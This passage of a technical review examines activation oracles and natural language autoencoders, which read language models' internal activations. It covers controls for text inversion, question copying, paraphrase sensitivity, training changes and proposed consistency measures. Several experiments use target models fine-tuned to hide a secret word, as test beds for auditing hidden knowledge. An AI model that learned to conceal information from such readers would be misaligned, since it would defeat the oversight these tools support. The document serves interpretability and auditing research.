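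| Currency of a country | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Country a food comes from | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Position of an athlete | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Sport of an athlete | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Company behind a product | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The scores for reconstructed text come from doing text inversion explicitly, in two steps. Li and colleagues trained a separate Llama model on 8.8 million passages to turn activations back into the text that produced them, then had an ordinary model answer questions from the reconstructed text. With the activations of every token at layer 15, the reconstructions were nearly perfect, scoring about 95 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap on which an exact copy gets 100.

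The trained reader could be working by text inversion, since text inversion alone would produce the same average on the six tasks, but this doesn't prove that it is. The trained reader scored 0.07 and 0.08 higher on the two athlete tasks. Practice at giving short answers could explain that, since an ordinary chat model may reach the 20-token limit before it gets to the answer. On Ministral, the text-only model had the higher average, 0.68 against 0.61.

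A single activation holds much less of the text. The best reconstructions from one activation scored only 13 on BLEU and tended to keep a sentence's structure while changing its details. For example, one reconstruction turned "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into a move to the Emirates Stadium in 2005. Even so, an ordinary model that answered from these reconstructions averaged about 0.31 across the six tasks, compared with just under 0.10 for Patchscopes with one activation from the same layer.

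*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) turned the two steps into a method. One model reconstructs the text from an activation without receiving any question, and another answers the question from the reconstruction alone. The question's wording can still affect the answer, but it can't affect the reconstruction, which a user can inspect. On passages of up to 64 tokens, the method scored 0.61 on questions about gist and details, against 0.42 for an activation oracle reading the same Llama model. It is less suited to finding secrets, because its training rewards reconstructions that match the text, not reports of what else the model computed.

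When the full text is available, an oracle has to beat a model that simply reads it. Bauer and colleagues compared the two on the question of why Qwen3-8B was about to change course in its reasoning. The original oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness with only the last token's activation, 1.94 with 20 activations, and 2.10 with 50. An ordinary Qwen3-8B with the full text scored about the same as the oracle with 20. The oracle's higher score with 50 is evidence that the activations add something, but the oracle, unlike the ordinary Qwen3-8B, had also trained on answering questions about a model.

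Bauer and colleagues tried a control without this imbalance. They trained a copy of the model on the same objective as the oracle but gave it all the text up to that point instead of activations. The copy has the same underlying weights as the target model, so it could in principle recompute the activations as it reads. It performed about as well as the oracle, but they ran the comparison only once, early in the project, and don't consider it strong evidence. If the result held for every task, an oracle would be no better than the text for monitoring a model. It could still show whether an activation contains a particular piece of information, or help audit a different model.

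### When the target model has learned something else

Li and colleagues built a dataset called PersonaQA to separate the oracle's knowledge from the target model's, which a text-only control can't do. The dataset gives each of 72 invented people a country and a favorite food, drink, music, sport and board game. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, and the target model trained on these texts. The target prompt contained only "My name is" and the person's name, so it included none of the facts.

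The dataset has three versions. In the original, the facts fit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the shuffled version, the attributes are swapped between people, so Mohammad Aziz comes from France and likes skiing. In the fantasy version, the names and facts are all made up, so Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

On the original version, the reader trained on LatentQA data got 72% of the countries right. That score alone doesn't show that it read the activations, because a name like Mohammad Aziz already suggests a country. On the shuffled version, its score fell to 3%. Li and colleagues then compared the reader's answers about the shuffled model with the original facts, which that model had not learned.

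| Attribute | Share matching what the target model learned | Share matching the original facts |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| Food | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Drink | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Music | 0.06 | 0.49 |
| Sport | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Board game | 0.01 | 0.42 |

The reader evidently recovered the name and gave the answer that usually goes with it. Li and colleagues take this to mean that it relied on its own knowledge. But the target model started from the same Llama weights and presumably makes the same associations, so its activations at "Mohammad Aziz" may encode a link to Pakistan. In that case, the reader's answer reflected something the target model had computed, though not the fact it learned in fine-tuning. The experiment with 200 invented people avoids this ambiguity because only the reader had learned about them, so the target model had nothing to associate with their names.

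The two scores for countries also don't quite fit a reader that uses only the name, because such a reader should match the original facts equally often whichever version the target model had learned. The actual reader matched them for 72% of the people when the target model had learned the original facts, and for 94% when the target model had learned different ones. Fine-tuning must have changed the activations in some way that affected the answers, but Li and colleagues don't explain how.

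The readers' low scores on the learned facts may partly reflect how hard those facts are to find in the activations. In the fantasy version, the target model completed sentences such as "x is from" with 50% to 92% accuracy, depending on the attribute, while both readers scored zero. But a reader that has never encountered the word "Veloria" is unlikely to write it. As a check, Li and colleagues trained linear probes on a larger fantasy set with at most ten possible answers per attribute, and the probes averaged only about 25%. A model may not retrieve someone's country until a prompt requires it, and "My name is" can be completed without it.

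Patchscopes scored 0.24 for sport and 0.27 for board games on the shuffled version, higher than the trained reader, but it had one attempt per layer and needed only one success. As a control, Li and colleagues gave an ordinary model the same number of attempts and no activations, and it scored 0.19 on both.

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled test with their own set of 100 people and got a more favorable result. Accuracy on the open-weight models rose from about 5% for an untrained reader to about 14% for the full oracle, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Often only three to five people in the set shared an attribute, so always giving one common answer would be right about 3% to 5% of the time. Answering from the name shouldn't do much better, because shuffling broke the link between names and facts. The 14% is therefore modest evidence that oracles can report what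 a target model has learned. Karvonen and colleagues don't say how many of the wrong answers were the ones usually associated with the name.

### The same tokens in a different context

PersonaQA requires a specially trained target model. Another control, which works with any model, keeps the tokens at the injected positions identical and changes the text before them. The activations still differ because attention brings in information from the earlier text, so an oracle that reads more from them than the tokens should be able to give different answers.

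Jakkli and colleagues wrote 25 pairs of problems, each with one complete version and one missing a key fact. For example, one version gives the length and width of a swimming pool, and the other gives only its floor area. In the replies, they found 54 phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that don't reveal whether anything is missing. They asked the oracle about the activations at these phrases in three conditions.

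| Problem | Phrase at the injected positions | Oracle reports missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | From the model's own reply | 59% |
| Incomplete | From the model's own reply | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the reply to the complete problem | 57% |

With identical phrases, the oracle gave the same classification for the complete and the incomplete problem in 53 of 54 cases. The percentages correspond to 32 "missing" answers for the complete problem and 31 for the incomplete one, so the one classification that changed went in the wrong direction. Changing the phrase while the problem stayed incomplete had a much larger effect, lowering the share of "missing" answers from 78% to 57%. The oracle's answers thus depended on the words at the injected positions and hardly at all on the problem. According to the detailed results, the oracle never correctly named the missing fact,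 although the post's summary reports one success.

A yes-or-no classification can hide a change in the underlying probabilities, as the default "No" did in the sycophancy test. There was also no positive control. A probe trained on the same activations to tell the two kinds of problem apart would have shown whether they contained the information. Bauer and colleagues suspect that an oracle may be unable to detect that a problem is missing information when the target model doesn't notice the gap, but in the original test the model was visibly confused.

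Jakkli and colleagues applied the same idea to points where a model changes course in its reasoning, typically at the word "Wait". The oracle gave a correct and specific reason for the change at about 230 of 2,300 such points. They then removed the cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text, which left about 100. They also tested a language model given only the tokens at the injected positions, and it got none of 181 cases right, compared with 51 when it was also given the user's prompt.

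They then took cases that the oracle had solved, edited the earlier reasoning so that the model would change course for a different reason, and kept the injected tokens the same. Many edits failed because the model no longer changed course or did so for an unrelated reason. Of the 15 edits that worked, the oracle's answer changed correctly in 8, stayed the same in 5 and changed to a wrong answer in 2.

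In all eight cases where the oracle's answer changed correctly, the new answer repeated a keyword from just before the injected tokens. In one example, the model checks that 17 × 23 = 391. In the original reasoning, it uses the difference-of-squares formula, and the oracle's answer includes "algebraic identities". In the edited version, it checks the last digit and states that this covers only the units digit, and the oracle's answer describes the model as uncertain about the result "beyond the last digit". The injected tokens are a full stop and "Wait," in both versions, so the change in the answer must have come from the activations. But anyone who had read the previous sentence would give the same answer, so text inversion is still the simplest explanation even though the oracle passed the swap test.

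The same limitation applies to a more encouraging result from AObench, a set of tests that Bauer and colleagues built for oracles. One test, "Not Just Reading Tokens", gives the oracle activations from the same tokens in different contexts and checks whether its answers differ meaningfully. Bauer and colleagues report that their newer oracles, which trained on different data and receive activations from several layers, improved significantly on this test. These oracles seem more sensitive to context than the one that gave the same classification 53 times out of 54.

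But the test requires only that the answers differ, not that they are right. An oracle could pass by picking up a few words from the preceding sentence or by inventing a new detail each time. Running the oracle twice on each set of activations would show how much its answers vary by chance. To rule out nearby words as the source of the answers, the experimenter could change only a distant part of the context, such as the user's original request, and leave the last few sentences as they were.

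### Answers that the text can't supply

Oracles did better in some of the tests that Jakkli and colleagues ran. In one, they steered the target model by adding a vector for "pirate" to its activations. At a strength of 0.5, the model wrote "Ahoy, matey!" At 0.15, its reply was almost the same as without steering, and a language model that read the reply detected no change, but the oracle described the target model as "contemplating the mysteries of the sea".

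Text inversion can't explain this, because the text had barely changed. But the test is easy in other respects. The experimenters put the concept directly into the activations, so the oracle didn't have to detect anything the model had computed, and talking like a pirate is one of the instructions in the oracles' training data. Testing a weak vector for a less familiar concept would be more informative.

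Two other positive results are harder to interpret. When Jakkli and colleagues offered four possible reasons for a change of course, the oracle chose correctly on 10 of 15 questions (66%), and a language model given only the injected tokens did so on 7 (47%). Guessing would get about 25%, so the options themselves probably gave hints. The oracle was also better than a language model with the same tokens at predicting the next tokens (F1, a measure of overlap, of 0.38 against 0.30) and especially the previous ones (0.45 against 0.20). This shows that the oracle gets information about the surrounding text from the activations, which is the skill that text inversion requires.

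The strictest swap changes the target model but keeps every word of the text. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) did this in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, using a different kind of activation reader. In a natural language autoencoder, one model describes an activation in a short paragraph and another reconstructs the activation from that paragraph. The autoencoder isn't built to answer a user's questions, so it has no oracle question to copy from. The researchers fine-tuned three copies of each of four models to hide the word "moon", "ship" or "snow", and ran the copies on the same prompts, which contain none of these words.

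At positions with identical text, the descriptions named the model's own secret word 12% to 25% of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8%. The same text led to three different answers, so the difference had to come from the target models. Activation oracles pass a similar test in the secret-word game, where all four scored far above the 5% possible without activations in free text.

These successes may not extend to everything an auditor wants to read. Jakkli and colleagues cite research suggesting that training a model on one narrow behavior adds a strong, fairly constant vector to its activations, much as steering does. A secret word that leaves such a vector at every token should be easier to read than a doubt that arises once in the middle of a calculation. Bersia and Gaintseva also found that fine-tuning can leave an oracle unable to report a particular concept, so an oracle that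 passes a swap test with some words can still fail with another.

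## Changes to training and injection

A control can reveal that an oracle answered from its question or from nearby text, but it doesn't improve the oracle. Several groups have tried to improve oracles by changing the training questions, the activations, the injection or the reward. Nearly all of them measured overall quality but not paraphrase robustness or question copying, so we can't tell from a higher score which kind of error became rarer.

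Bauer and colleagues made the most systematic attempt. They started from the original oracle recipe, changed one part at a time, and scored each oracle on the 11 tests of AObench. They adjusted the scores for chance, so guessing should score about 0.

| Change | Gain on AObench |
|---|---|
| New open questions in place of the LatentQA data | 0.066 (from 0.244 to 0.310) |
| Text written by the target model in place of web text | 0.030 (from 0.244 to 0.274) |
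| Layer 22 of 36 instead of layer 18 | 0.025 |
| Five adjacent layers, 21 to 25 | 0.05 |
| Full recipe, including stronger injection | 0.191 (from 0.244 to 0.435) |

None of the 11 tests compares an oracle's answers to different wordings of the same question or counts words copied from the question. In the secret-word test, answering "secret" lowers the score, as does any other wrong answer. Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal but say the oracles became much more pleasant to use.

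### Questions about the rest of the reasoning

The largest single gain came from new open questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a piece of the target model's written reasoning into an earlier and a later part, then wrote a question about the later part. The oracle had to answer it using activations from only the earlier part. Sonnet was instructed to choose questions that would be hard to answer from the earlier text but plausibly answerable from that text's activations.

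Suppose the target model is writing a dinner plan and has just added up the cost of the food. In its next sentence, it mentions that one guest is vegetarian and replaces the main course. The question might be "Why does the model change the menu?" Someone who had read only the sum would have to guess, but the activations might already encode the reason. An oracle can't do well on such questions by reconstructing the last few words, so training on them should discourage text inversion.

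Sonnet had no access to the activations when it judged what they might contain. If they didn't yet encode the vegetarian guest, the oracle would be learning to guess, which is the fault that Bauer and colleagues find in the LatentQA data. The question can also reveal part of the answer, because its author has read the answer. "Why does the model change the menu?" reveals that the menu changes. An oracle that uses such hints in training is learning the same habit that leads to question copying. Running it on these questions without activations would show how often the hints are enough to produce the answer.

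The gain of 0.066 also can't be attributed to the split alone, because the new data differ from LatentQA in three ways: the questions concern later reasoning, the text comes from the target model, and a newer model wrote the questions. Bauer and colleagues found the new oracle more specific and better at following instructions. The full recipe raised the score for specific answers from 0.076 to 0.205. A generic answer such as "secret" would presumably score badly on that test, so it is the closest thing AObench has to a measure of question copying.

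### More layers, positions and on-policy text

The original oracles learned to predict nearby tokens partly in web text, where the next words depend mostly on what the author wrote before. Bauer and colleagues used the target model's own reasoning instead. The target model was about to write the next words itself, so its activations should contain more information about them. The gain was small, perhaps because the reasoning was mostly about mathematics. The new questions use the same kind of text, so the gain from them may overlap with this one.

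Giving the reader several layers helps when a single layer lacks the information. Bauer and colleagues saw the largest benefit in tests that compare a fine-tuned model with the original. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a similar effect in a reader trained on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B. It named six secret words, including "moon" and "ship", more reliably when they gave it an earlier layer. A version that received 28 layers together did better on those words. Using more layers makes the prompt longer. With one placeholder for each vector, five layers at 20 tokens need 100 placeholders.

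Bauer and colleagues report that using activations from more positions reduced hallucinations roughly in proportion to the number of activations. They suggest that the relevant information is spread over many tokens. But Li and colleagues found that using more positions also makes the input text easier to reconstruct.

When Bazzani and Mossing gave a reader 12 consecutive positions instead of one, it learned to quote the source text, and the longest run of words it shared with that text grew from 2.8 tokens to 11.2 on average. An oracle that makes fewer things up because it has recovered more of the text is better for many purposes, but it isn't reading more of what the target model computed. Extra activations could also reduce the distortion from question wording by making the right answer more likely than a generic word from the question, but neither group tested this.

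### Injection strength

In the standard injection formula, the strength s is the length of the added vector relative to the placeholder's own state r. If the target activation h is perpendicular to r, the Pythagorean theorem gives the length of the sum r′, and the cosines follow from it:

cosine of r′ with h = s / √(1 + s²)

cosine of r′ with r = 1 / √(1 + s²)

A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 that they are perpendicular.

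| Strength s | Length of the sum, relative to r | Cosine with the target activation | Cosine with the placeholder's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 4.12 | 0.97 | 0.24 |

At strength 1, the result points as much toward the question mark as toward the activation. At strength 2, it points much more toward the activation, and each further increase changes the direction less.

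These figures are illustrative rather than measured, and real activations needn't be perpendicular to the placeholder's state. If the cosine between the activation and that state were 0.3, the figures at strength 2 would be 0.92 and 0.64. Cosine also doesn't measure how much information the later layers can use, since those layers may learn to ignore a placeholder component that stays nearly constant.

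Bauer and colleagues doubled the injection strength and found a small improvement overall. Their hallucination score, on which higher is better, rose from 79% to 85%. The score averages four tests of whether the oracle avoids obviously wrong answers, identifies the subject of the problem, detects missing information, and can predict a number. They suggest that language models tend to give all tokens similar weight, while an oracle must get nearly the whole answer from a few placeholders. A longer vector may help overcome that tendency.

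Stronger injection could reduce question copying only indirectly, by giving the activations more influence on the answer relative to the question's wording. An oracle with injection at double strength might still answer "secret", and the four tests wouldn't detect this.

### Replacing the embedding

Natural language autoencoders go further and remove the placeholder's state. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) rescale the activation to a fixed length and use it in place of the placeholder's embedding, the vector that enters the first layer. In their open-weight models, that length is much greater than an ordinary embedding's. The researchers suspect that a long vector passes through the early layers with little change and reaches the layers that can interpret it.

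Bauer and colleagues report that every oracle they trained on Qwen3-8B with this kind of injection did significantly worse than with the original formula, though they ran no formal comparison. The two methods also differ in three ways. One replaces a vector before the first layer at a fixed length, while the other adds to a vector after the second layer at a matched length. They favor the choice of layer as the explanation, since the vectors change direction sharply in the first layer and much less from one layer to the next after that.

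The fixed length could also matter. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found their reader sensitive to it and chose it by a sweep, while Bauer and colleagues don't say whether they tuned it. Replacement can work. Karvonen and colleagues used it in the first layer of their Claude Haiku 3.5 oracle, which did best on the shuffled biographies, and Bazzani and Mossing trained useful autoencoders with it on Qwen3-8B itself. The informal result again concerns overall quality, and is little more than a reason to keep addition in an oracle for Qwen3-8B.

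### Descriptions without a question

An autoencoder can't copy the user's question because the user doesn't ask one. Its prompt is always the same request for a few snippets of text that describe the vector, and training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction of the activation. If an auditor gets a description about a Russian-speaking user without mentioning Russian, that is better evidence than the same description given in response to a question about Russian.

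The description can still be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims usually fit the theme of the text, such as a king from the right dynasty whom the text never mentions. Rewarding reconstruction doesn't reliably remove them. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B in which one autoencoder started from plausible claims and another from implausible ones. After training, the first explained 0.70 of the variation in the activations and the second explained 0.68, although fewer than 1% of the second autoencoder's claims were plausible. The plausible share of the first autoencoder's claims fell from 21% to 7.6%.

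Words can also recur in descriptions when no question suggests them. When *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested models with different secret words, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions for models with other secret words. If a model's secret word had been "book", an auditor who relied on its appearance in the descriptions would have been right, but on weak evidence.

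Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then turned their describing models into oracles by fine-tuning them on the LatentQA questions. These oracles did better than one fine-tuned from a model with no earlier practice on activations, but the sensitivity to wording returned. Simple rewordings shifted scores by ±10%, whichever way the researchers had prepared the model beforehand. This brief but direct measurement suggests that practice at describing activations doesn't remove that sensitivity.

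The printed example mixes two changes, however. "Why did the assistant answer with this?" is an open question, while "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" names a motive and can be answered yes or no. The two differ more like the open and closed car-wash questions than like two paraphrases.

For comparison, the same group trained other models to predict the tokens before an activation. After two or three million examples, these oracles ignored the question in one test and tried to reproduce the preceding text. An oracle that does this gives the same answer however the question is worded, so it would get a perfect score on a test of paraphrase robustness.

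An autoencoder also moves the wording problem to a later step, when a person or model answers questions from its descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B infer facts such as a writer's native language, either from the text or from descriptions of the activations, using 32 wordings of the request. The model was more accurate with the descriptions under almost every wording. This supports the comparison between the two sources, but they don't report how often rewording the request changed an individual answer.

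### Rewarding answers that change with the activations

The swap test from the previous section can serve as a training signal. An oracle that answers "secret" whatever the activations contain would get no reward, so this change targets question copying more directly than any other in the recipe. Bauer and colleagues tried it with reinforcement learning, in which the oracle writes several answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. A language model judged whether the answer changed when the activations came from a meaningfully different context, and whether the answer was specific, added insight, followed the instructions and avoided clear errors.

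Scores rose on some tests and fell on others, and Bauer and colleagues aren't confident the result is more useful to researchers. They blame the judge, which didn't reliably separate good answers from bad ones even with written criteria. An earlier attempt with preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, often made the model's output repetitive.

The swap criterion can punish a correct reply, because it rewards a changed answer even when both texts have the same right answer, for example when both are in English and the question is about their language. Text inversion and invented details can also pass, as in the same-tokens test. The demand for specific answers further encourages invention, and a judge that can't check the details will accept much of it. Bauer and colleagues report no separate figures for question copying or paraphrase robustness,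 so the reward may have reduced copying and done harm elsewhere.

Bazzani and Mossing based their reward on a judge that compared each claim in a description with the source text and with several continuations of that text written by the target model. When they applied this reward throughout training, false claims became rarer mainly because the descriptions became vague. Applying it only for the last fifty steps improved accuracy with only a slight increase in vagueness, but the reader also became less sensitive to concepts that the experimenters had added to the activations. A reward for agreement with the text gives no credit for true claims about things the text doesn't show.

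### Reconstructing the text before answering

AVPO, the two-step method that Zhao and colleagues published in September 2026, accepts that limit. In detail, a reading goes like this:

1. Run the target model on a text of up to 64 tokens and save the last token's activation at one layer.
2. Convert the activation into 64 vectors and put them at the start of a second model's prompt. The rest of the prompt is always "What does this representation encode?"
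3. Let this second model, the inverter, reconstruct the source text.
4. Give the reconstruction and the user's question to a frozen model, Qwen3-32B, which has access to neither the activation nor the source text.

Because reading and answering are separate steps, a user can often tell which one failed. In the example about Japan, if the reconstruction mentions Japan but the final answer is "the dollar", the answering step failed. If the reconstruction mentions Mexico instead, the reading step failed. A detail missing from the reconstruction is harder to interpret, since the activation may lack it or the inverter may have failed to recover it.

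The method can't recover the krone, because a perfect reconstruction would read "She flew home to Japan" and the frozen model would output "the yen".

The inverter first learns to reproduce source texts. It then writes eight reconstructions of each training text, and automatic scoring identifies better and worse ones for preference optimization. By default, 35% of the score depends on whether Qwen3-32B can use the reconstruction to answer a question about the text's gist, 35% on whether it can answer one about a detail, and 30% on matching names and numbers. The table shows results for activations from Llama-3.1-8B. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes the strongest earlier method, a reader that also trains on reconstruction first but then learns to answer questions directly.

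| Reader | Gist | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 0.380 | 0.465 |
| Reader trained on the LatentQA method | 0.422 | 0.527 |
| *Universal Activation Verbalizer* | 0.454 | 0.531 |
| AVPO with a Llama inverter, before preference training | 0.415 | 0.500 |
| The same, after four rounds | 0.593 | 0.624 |
| AVPO with a Qwen3-4B inverter, before preference training | 0.346 | 0.433 |
| The same, after four rounds | 0.625 | 0.623 |

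The gains over the strongest earlier method are up to 17.1 percentage points for gist and 9.3 for details. They came from preference training, which none of the other readers had, and not from separating the two steps. Before preference training, both inverters did worse than the best reader that receives the question directly, even though a 32-billion-parameter model answered the questions for them.

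The same Qwen3-32B also scored the answers in training and in this test, so the inverter may have adapted to its judge. But some of the gain is real, because a different judge raised the Llama inverter's score for recovering intent from 0.64 to 0.77 on harmful requests, which were a kind of text absent from its training.

Summaries of patient notes show what the preference training cost. The last column gives the scores for answering with no information about the patient.

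| | Activation oracle | AVPO before preference training | AVPO after four rounds | No information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct name | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Invented name | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Age within two years | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Correct sex | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

When asked for a name, the oracle almost always made one up. AVPO usually gave none, which is far more useful to anyone relying on the answer. But preference training reduced its accuracy on the patient's sex from 0.96 to chance. The activations clearly held this information, and the first version of the inverter could recover it. The reconstructions also became repetitive. After four rounds, 37% of the Qwen3-4B inverter's outputs were mostly repeated phrases, up from 1.5%.

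Zhao and colleagues did not measure either of the two failures that concern wording. They asked one question about each text's gist and one about a detail, without paraphrasing either, so it remains unknown how consistently the frozen model answers reworded questions. An invented patient name isn't question copying, because the question doesn't contain the name.

### Later oracles and reworded questions

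Later oracles mostly differ from earlier ones in receiving more activations. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses a recipe by Choi and colleagues for Qwen3.6-27B that feeds activations from every layer of the target model into the matching layer of the oracle. Questions about the user and prediction of nearby web text each make up three eighths of the training data. In the remaining quarter, the oracle predicts the target model's replies and its next step of reasoning. The description doesn't mention training the oracle to give the same answer when a question is worded differently.

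An oracle in *Telling FIBS* (2026) also reads all 64 layers at every position. Its score is the probability of "No" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Those two answers always accounted for at least 99.7% of the total probability, so generic words could not outrank them. A default toward one answer could still shift the scores, however. Other researchers, including Donnelly and colleagues (November 2026), have kept the original method.

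Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, report that their reader is robust to changes in the prompt. Its task is always to explain features, which are directions that a separate method has extracted from a model's activations. Rewording a request for an explanation is a milder test than rewording a question about a currency, because the request contains no candidate answer for the reader to copy.

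The closest example of training for consistent answers comes from medical imaging. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies MedGemma-4B, a model that answers questions about medical images. The researchers collected 158 cases in which rewording a yes-or-no question reversed the answer and used them to look for the cause inside the model. They then trained an adapter to make the answers more consistent and tested it on 200 other question pairs, chosen because the model had been nearly undecided on them.

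An oracle could train in a similar way. For two wordings q₁ and q₂ of the same question about the same activations h, the training loss could be

error on q₁ + error on q₂ + λ · D(answers to q₁ given h, answers to q₂ given h)

where D measures how far apart the two sets of answer probabilities are and λ sets how much that difference counts. The error terms are necessary because an oracle that always says "No" makes D zero. Adding examples with the same question and different activations, each with its own right answer, would penalize copying at the same time. An oracle that reconstructs the text and answers from that could still do well on all of it, unless some of the right answers depend on things that only the target model has learned.

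## Measuring sensitivity to wording separately from failure to read

When an oracle gives a wrong answer, it may have been unable to give the right one under any wording, or it might have given it if the question had been worded differently. Accuracy counts both cases as the same error. To separate them, an experimenter has to vary the wording and the activations independently and record every answer. Each of the main experiments did part of this.

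| Experiment | Held fixed | Wordings | Scoring | Explanations left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, simple facts | Activations, layer | 5 neutral and 2 misleading per task | Expected answer anywhere in 20 tokens | Changed meaning, answers cut off |
| *Committed Before Reasoning*, car wash | Activations, positions, injection | 2 open, 1 closed | Whether the oracle answered "walk" (matching rule not stated) | The oracle's own opinion, the narrower choice |
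| Torrielli and colleagues, secret words | The same questions and target prompts for all 20 words | 3, pooled | First of the 20 words to appear | The effect of any single wording |
| Donnelly and colleagues, evaluation or deployment | Activations | 2 orders, with and without an instruction | Difference between two logits | Cues in the target prompt |
| Jakkli and colleagues, missing information | Tokens at the injected positions | Not compared | "Missing" or not | A default answer, no information in the activations |

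Torrielli and colleagues have the most complete design, because they combined every question with every target model and target prompt. But they then pooled the wordings, which hid the differences between them. Jo isolated the wording well but tried unrelated activations only with the closed question. The missing-information test measures how an oracle responds to its activations and can't measure sensitivity to wording.

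### Four measures

Results would be easier to compare if experimenters reported these four quantities. An item here is one set of activations.

- Accuracy change: the share of right answers under one wording minus the share under another.
- Flip rate: the share of items that get different answers under the two wordings. A narrower version counts only changes between right and wrong.
- Copy rate: how often the oracle answers with a certain word when the question contains it, minus how often it gives that word when the question doesn't.
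- Swap response: the share of items for which the oracle switches to the new right answer when the activations change and the question stays the same.

The copy rate subtracts how often the oracle gives a word when the question doesn't mention it, because a word can be a common guess even then. If an oracle answers "the dollar" for 30% of countries when the question mentions the dollar and for 12% when it doesn't, the copy rate is 18 percentage points.

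Suppose an oracle reads 100 items under wordings A and B. It gets 60 right under A and 58 under B. From A to B, 11 answers change from right to wrong and nine from wrong to right.

| | Right under B | Wrong under B |
|---|---|---|
| Right under A | 49 | 11 |
| Wrong under A | 9 | 31 |

Average accuracy moves by 2 percentage points, but 20 items switch between right and wrong. The full flip rate, which counts any change of answer, may be higher, because the 31 items that are wrong both times may have a different wrong answer each time. If 12 of them do, the full flip rate is 32%.

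A standard significance test would not reveal this. McNemar's test, which Li and colleagues use elsewhere to compare readers, checks whether more items change in one direction than in the other, not whether the wording affects the answers. For 11 against 9, the p-value is about 0.82, so there is no evidence that A is a better wording than B.

The same counts roughly separate sensitivity to wording from failure to read. The oracle answered 69 items correctly under at least one wording, so it could apparently read those. It got 49 of the 69 (71%) right under both wordings. It got the remaining 31 items wrong under both, so those may be failures to read. For a weak reader such as Patchscopes, this split is more useful than the change in accuracy.

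However, lucky guesses inflate the 69, and each extra wording adds another chance to guess right. With two options and two wordings, an oracle that guessed at random would be right at least once on 75% of items. For an oracle that samples its answers, the flip rate between two runs of the same question is the baseline for the flip rate between wordings.

### Sensitivity and consistency

Comparing wordings in pairs becomes awkward when there are a dozen of them. In *What Did I Do Wrong?*, Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024) define two measures that cover any number of wordings. They designed the measures for ordinary language models that classify text.

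For one item, let p(c) be the share of wordings that lead to answer c, and let C be the number of possible answers. Then

sensitivity = −Σ p(c) ln p(c) / ln C

Sensitivity is 0 if every wording gets the same answer and 1 if the answers spread evenly over all C possibilities. Computing it doesn't require knowing the right answer, so an auditor could use it in a real case.

In the secret-word game, C would be 21, for the 20 words and one category for everything else. If three wordings get "moon", "moon" and "secret", the sensitivity is 0.637 / 3.045, or 0.21. Three different answers give 0.36, the maximum for three wordings. Scores are therefore hard to compare between experiments with different numbers of wordings or possible answers. Errica and colleagues also use the extra category for invalid answers. With an oracle, "secret", "password" and "yes" would all fall into it, so the score would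 not count a change from one to another.

The second measure compares two items, x and x′, that have the same right answer:

consistency = 1 − ½ Σ |p(c for x) − p(c for x′)|

Consistency between two items is 1 if they get the same mixture of answers across rewordings. Errica and colleagues suggest that when a model is sensitive but consistent, the rewordings cause similar mistakes across items and the prompt needs improving. Low consistency suggests a problem with the model itself.

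This interpretation needs care because the formula compares each item's mix of answers without accounting for which wording produced which answer. Suppose one item gets "moon" under wordings 1 and 2 and "secret" under 3 and 4, while another gets the reverse. Their consistency is 1, although no wording is worse than the others. Finding a bad wording requires comparing the items one wording at a time.

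A model can also be less sensitive to wording on a task where it is less accurate. With 30 wordings, Llama-3-70B had a sensitivity of 0.127 and an F1 score (close to accuracy here) of 0.848 when it sorted questions into six types. When it sorted scientific papers into seven fields, its sensitivity was 0.043 and its F1 score was 0.627. An oracle that always answers "secret" would have a sensitivity of 0, regardless of its accuracy.

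### Two questions and two sets of activations

An experimenter can test whether a stable oracle reads its activations or ignores them by crossing two questions with two sets of activations. In the secret-word game, the experimenter would run the same target prompt through a model that hides "moon" and a model that hides "ship", then ask the oracle both "What is the secret word in this text?" and "Which noun do these hints describe?" about each model's activations. The table shows the answers that would point to each explanation.

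| Explanation | "Secret word" question, moon model | "Secret word" question, ship model | "Noun" question, moon model | "Noun" question, ship model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reading | moon | ship | moon | ship |
| Wording sensitivity | moon | ship | yes | yes |
| Question copying | secret | secret | noun | noun |
| Fixed default | password | password | password | password |

If an oracle answers "secret" both times to one question but "moon" and "ship" to the other, it is copying under the first wording but can clearly read the activations.

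The target prompt has to be the same for both models, to rule out text inversion.

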